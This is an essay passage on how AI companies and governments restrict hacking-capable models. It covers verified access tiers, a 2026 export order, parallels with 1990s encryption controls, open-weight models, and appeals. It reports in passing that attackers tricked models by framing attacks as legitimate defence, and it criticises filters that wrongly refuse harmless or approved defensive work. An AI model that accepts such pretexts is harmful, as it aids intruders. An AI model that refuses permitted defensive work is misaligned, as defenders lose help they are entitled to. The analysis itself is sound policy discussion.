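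Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send a model real attack records, and 50 of them are attackers. Without an identity check, the company can refuse everyone, which shuts out 950 defenders, or help everyone, including the 50 attackers. With a check that 90 percent of the defenders and 10 percent of the attackers pass, it can help 855 defenders and 5 attackers.

Filters can also consider context, such as a user's explanation of the work, but attackers can invent an explanation. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into treating the work as legitimate defence. Companies therefore have good reason not to relax their safeguards just because a user claims to be under attack.

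Verified access would probably have helped Hugging Face if the company had arranged it before the attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the breach. Under the October 2026 rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, incident response and malware analysis fall under Defense Access, the lowest of three access levels. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a company that applied on the first day might have spent half the attack waiting for a decision.

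Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, proposes emergency approval during major incidents, with a log of everything the user does. Ondrejka, an executive at a military software company, declares a commercial interest in the rules and concedes that an intruder could steal an approved user's credentials. An emergency route makes this risk worse, because someone posing as a desperate victim would have the best excuse for skipping the usual checks.

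Approval in advance avoids the rush, but Anthropic warns that approved users still meet some mistaken refusals. They must also send their data to the company, whereas running GLM-5.2 locally kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside Hugging Face. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the breach, argues in an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that an exception process is no substitute for a local model the team has already tested. This seems right for organisations that can afford the hardware. Others will need verified access, or a security firm that has it.

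### When encryption counted as a weapon

The US government has restricted encryption on national-security grounds before. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for much of the twentieth century its users were almost all governments and armies. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes how American law classed encryption products as munitions until 1996, even as businesses and ordinary computer users began to need them. In 1994 the government treated keys longer than 40 bits as strong encryption and refused most applications to export software that used them, though it was more lenient about products that protected financial information.

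A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. A computer trying a billion keys a second would get through all of them in about 18 minutes, but would need about ten billion trillion years for a 128-bit key. Export-grade encryption could therefore stop a casual snoop but not an intelligence agency, which was the purpose of the limit.

US export controls on encryption left foreign customers of American companies with weaker protection. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus often had to make a separate version of their software for export, with the encryption weakened or removed. Many companies could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one at home as well, which left some Americans less secure too.

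The controls did much less to stop a determined criminal. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files, which soon reached users abroad. The Justice Department investigated him for three years. Foreign companies were also selling encryption. In a 1998 study, the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, and said they had no discernible effect on national security. The projected range is very wide, and the claim about security is hard to check because intelligence agencies would have kept any successes secret.

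The rules produced some odd results. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could send Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* abroad. The State Department allowed the book, which had computer code printed in it, but put a disk containing the same code under strict export controls.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish online an encryption program he had written as a student at Berkeley, and he challenged the rules in court. A federal judge found them unconstitutional in August 1997, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Fletcher, who wrote the appeal decision, objected that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

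Fletcher did not rule out every licensing scheme. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, an acceptable scheme could delay publication only for a brief, specified period. Applicants would need a quick appeal to a judge, and the government would have to prove to that judge that suppression was necessary.

The court soon withdrew the decision, in September 1999, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories) recounts that the Clinton administration had relaxed the export controls anyway by the turn of the millennium. Bernstein's case probably added to the pressure, but so did American companies losing business to foreign competitors.

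Relaxing the rules did not remove the weak encryption from software already in use. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that someone who could intercept a connection could make some websites fall back on export-grade encryption, then read or change the traffic. At first, 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Threatpost describes two other attacks from about the same time that also exploited leftovers from the 1990s.

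Software makers share the blame for not removing the obsolete option years earlier, but they had built it in because of the controls. By the time anyone demonstrated these attacks, a measure meant to help American spies read foreign messages was endangering websites in the United States and abroad.

### Is an AI model like encryption?

EFF, an American digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, sees the same mistake in the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In both cases, officials used export rules to keep a security tool from foreigners, and people at home lost protection too. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised and signed the letter.

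The comparison holds better for some features than for others.

| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | A hosted AI model that can hack | An open-weight model that can hack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people get | Software they can copy | Answers from a company's computers | A file they can copy |
| Who gains from open access | Mainly people protecting their data, but also criminals hiding theirs | Attackers and defenders | Attackers and defenders |
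| Whether the supplier can withdraw it | No | Yes | No |

Encryption and hacking-capable models differ most in their offence-defence balance. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages but doesn't help the criminal read anyone else's, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help someone break into other people's computers. The failure of the encryption controls therefore doesn't show that all restrictions on hacking-capable models will fail or do more harm than good.

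The legal comparison is also imperfect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person using Fable 5 never receives its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. American export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. The essay calls it a stretch to treat a model's answer as a release of the model. The department could reply that access makes distillation possible. But the rules already exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

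Publishing a model's weights is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do, but Fletcher's reasoning relied partly on source code being text that people write for other people to read. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody writes for others to read, so a court could accept the argument for encryption code and reject it for an open-weight model.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, explains how the order might look to the government. If officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This is more reasonable for a hosted model than it was for encryption, because the company can restore the service once those questions are settled. Anthropic had Fable 5 running again within three weeks, and the suspension left no weakened software behind.

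A closer parallel with export-grade encryption would be a model that its developer had deliberately made worse at security work. Axios reports that experts fear AI companies will remove abilities defenders rely on, to avoid similar orders. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 is a mild example, because it blocks harmless programming requests more often, though the company can adjust it. If programmers come to depend on models that are bad at noticing flaws, the flawed code they write may stay in use for decades.

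### The case for open-weight models

A defender doesn't need anyone's permission to use an open-weight model. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without proving its identity, and nobody could have switched off its copy during the attack by ordering a company to do so. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need powerful models, especially open ones. His company's business is hosting such models, but he was drawing on a real experience.

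Open weights also allow more outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine how the model works, test its safeguards without an account that the developer might close, and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. With a hosted model, the developer can change or withdraw the version that researchers studied.

These benefits have to be weighed against misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a test based on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. An assessor would take a particular threat, such as attackers using a model to find software flaws, and work through six steps:

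1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate how serious it already is without open models.
3. Consider how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed earlier studies against this framework and found that most had not shown how much open models added to existing risk. For example, a study might report that a model gave dangerous instructions without checking whether a search engine would have given the same ones. The framework resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, but it also covers the defences that people have or could build.

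This test works well for the bypass behind the June order, which added almost nothing to what weaker models could already do. The test is essentially the first criterion in the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting.

The test is harder to apply to GLM-5.2 because the answer depends on what the model is compared with. It trails the best closed models by several months, so it adds little to what they can do. But those models block many of the requests an attacker would make, while AISI found that the safeguards on open-weight models barely hinder misuse. GLM-5.2 may add quite a lot to what an ordinary criminal could do before. The most relevant baseline is what attackers can actually use, including stolen accounts, resold access and older open models.

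### A release nobody can recall

Critics of open weights usually reply that the developer can't take a released model back. If a company misjudges a hosted model, it can withdraw the model or strengthen the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model causes $10 million of damage a month. If the model is hosted and the company notices and withdraws it after two months, the damage is $20 million. If the model is already on thousands of computers and defenders need two years to adapt, the damage is $240 million. A lack of evidence of harm before release is therefore less reassuring for an open model.

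The same permanence helps defenders, who keep their copies whatever the developer or a government later decides. But they could get most of that benefit from a release a few months later, when developers and defenders would know more about the risk.

The marginal risk test can also miss danger that grows gradually. If each new open model makes attackers 10 percent more effective than the one before it, every developer can say that its own release adds little. But after ten releases, attackers are about 2.6 times as effective as at the start. Each assessment may be correct, yet nobody has decided whether the total increase is acceptable. Developers could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the beginning of 2025. If the total increase passed an agreed level, they would need to show that defences had improved too.

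Events in 2025 and 2026 support both sides. Open models were good enough to help Hugging Face when commercial ones refused, but they also contributed to the rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in the autumn. Good security practice would have stopped most of those attacks. Developers can also make an open model safer by filtering some biological knowledge out of its training data, but filtering doesn't work for hacking.

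A restriction in one country may also lead people to switch to another country's open models rather than stop using open models. Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. This figure covers all uses, so it does not show how many people use the models for security. Still, if American companies published no capable open models, defenders who needed one would probably choose a Chinese model, as Hugging Face did, and so would attackers. Ondrejka wants the US government to fund American alternatives, partly because classified networks cannot connect to a commercial service.

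Withholding weights seems most useful when a model is far ahead of anything attackers can get, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April. Once several comparable models are available to download, withholding another mostly affects defenders and researchers, unless the new model is much cheaper or easier to use.

### Who chooses the defenders?

A company that gives defenders early access has to decide who counts as a defender. Project Glasswing focused on widely used software, which left small organisations and many volunteer maintainers dependent on what others chose to prioritise.

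Anthropic's October rules are more open. Individuals, including maintainers and independent researchers, can apply for Defense Access by showing government identification. They need a paid account and, from 15 December 2026, a phishing-resistant login. Most security teams could meet these requirements, but a technician who looks after a water utility's computers one day a week may not be able to.

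The higher levels are harder to enter:

- *Red Team Access* covers authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work.
- *Specialized Access* covers the most dangerous tests, such as those on power grids and systems that move money between banks. Only organisations can apply, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

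Stricter checks make sense for more dangerous work, but they favour established firms. A talented researcher in a country with few certification courses may find it hard to qualify, even through a local firm. Foreign organisations' access also depends on American policy. In June, for example, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before partners abroad did. Ondrejka's proposal for full-strength tools would similarly start with federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, and its measure of success is how quickly American defenders get access.

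The companies also gain power over the security business. Under Anthropic's rules, a firm that wants to use these models to serve its customers needs separate approval for each product or service. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers give the model their own instructions. It has good reason to be cautious, since such products could pass restricted abilities to people nobody has checked. But Anthropic also sells security products, so it is deciding what potential competitors can offer. The rules normally require Anthropic to keep records of approved users' work, which helps it detect misuse but also gives it a detailed view of other organisations' weaknesses.

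This means that a refused applicant has to trust Anthropic's motives, although it doesn't show that the company has treated anyone unfairly. The need for trust is less of a problem when there is more than one supplier, because a team that Anthropic refuses might still qualify with OpenAI or Google, or run an open-weight model.

### Checking the claims behind a restriction

Restriction makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the restriction is necessary. When a company says a model is too dangerous to release, most researchers can't test the model themselves. EFF suspects that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos encouraged exaggerated fears. AISI's tests are good evidence against the suggestion that the model's abilities were mostly hype. But AISI had access that most researchers lack, and its results don't help researchers who want to study a different question.

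During the encryption dispute, in 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of the keys. The encryption method was secret, so the government invited a panel of experts to examine it, and the panel was very positive. When the public could comment on the whole plan, only 2 of 320 comments were favourable. Then Matt Blaze, who later publicised the weakness in master-keyed locks, discovered that users could get round the part of the system that gave the government access. The panel may have been right about the encryption method, but it took an outsider to find a serious fault in the rest of the system.

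Secrecy about the government's reasons does similar harm. The June order to Anthropic was a confidential letter, and its text became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Lawyers could then see that it cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, although it applied to foreign nationals from all countries. It did not explain what military intelligence use the government was worried about. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts for defensive work, but most other experts could not check this.

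Biologists face a similar problem when restrictions keep them from seeing the data behind a claim that something is dangerous. Some details in both fields may be too dangerous to publish, but a company or government can usually disclose which tests it ran, what it compared the results with and who reviewed them.

### Criteria, appeals and end dates

Published criteria are the easiest remedy, and AI companies have begun to use them. Anthropic publishes what each level of access allows, what evidence applicants need and how long a decision should take. This helps small firms prepare and lets outsiders criticise the criteria. Outsiders still can't tell from the criteria whether the company applies them consistently, so companies could also report how many applications they refuse, by country and size of organisation.

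Ondrejka suggests other useful figures, such as how long an authorised defender waits for access and how often a model refuses approved defensive work. Nobody publishes these routinely. They would be easy to collect, and they would show whether a programme that looks generous helps defenders during an attack. The number of refusals alone could be misleading, however, because a company could lower it by ignoring misuse.

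Appeals are rarer. A refused applicant to Anthropic's programme can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The company can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applying again is quicker than most appeals, but the same company makes the second decision. The IBBIS scheme for biological data goes further by giving refused applicants a list of reasons, which they can dispute. AI companies could copy this and add an outside reviewer for higher levels of access, where a refusal could put a testing firm out of business.

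An appeals process would have to keep some information secret, because if a company explained exactly which behaviour had raised suspicion, attackers could avoid that behaviour next time. Having a reviewer see the full evidence and give the applicant only a summary would reduce this risk, but the applicant would then find it harder to correct a mistake.

Fletcher's conditions still seem a good model for government restrictions, even though the decision has no legal force. An emergency order could last a few weeks, after which officials would have to convince a judge to extend it. This would preserve the ability to act quickly that Loveless describes, and put the burden of proof on the people who have seen the secret evidence. The June order ended within three weeks through negotiation with Anthropic. Smaller companies might not have had the staff or public support to negotiate as effectively.

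Outside review had some success when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation endorsed Fable 5's safeguards, because the public no longer had only the company's word for them. But the centre is part of the department that issued the order, so it was not independent of the government. Politics can also make independence hard to establish. Axios reported that Anthropic brought in an outside security researcher who had sat on several government advisory boards, and that the administration portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". Reviewers chosen by more than one party before a dispute would be harder to dismiss.

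Anthropic has called for a durable and transparent process, with rules that apply equally to all leading developers. A common standard would prevent the government from singling out one company and stop companies from competing by lowering their requirements. It could also favour the largest developers, who can most easily afford the paperwork. A regulator could limit this by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of hacking ability.

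End dates for secrecy have been used longest in software. Under Project Zero's deadline, nobody has to decide case by case whether secrecy has lasted long enough. Setting an end date for restrictions on AI models is harder, because nobody knows in advance when attackers will catch up. A company could instead commit to reviewing a restriction every three months, and whenever an open-weight model matched the restricted model in independent tests. An annual review would often come too late, since open models are only four to seven months behind by AISI's measurements.

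Such a review should not automatically lift every safeguard, because a hosted model may still be easier to use than an open one, and some attackers will not bother to set up an open model themselves. But the company would have to explain what the restriction still prevents and compare that with the number of defenders it turns away.
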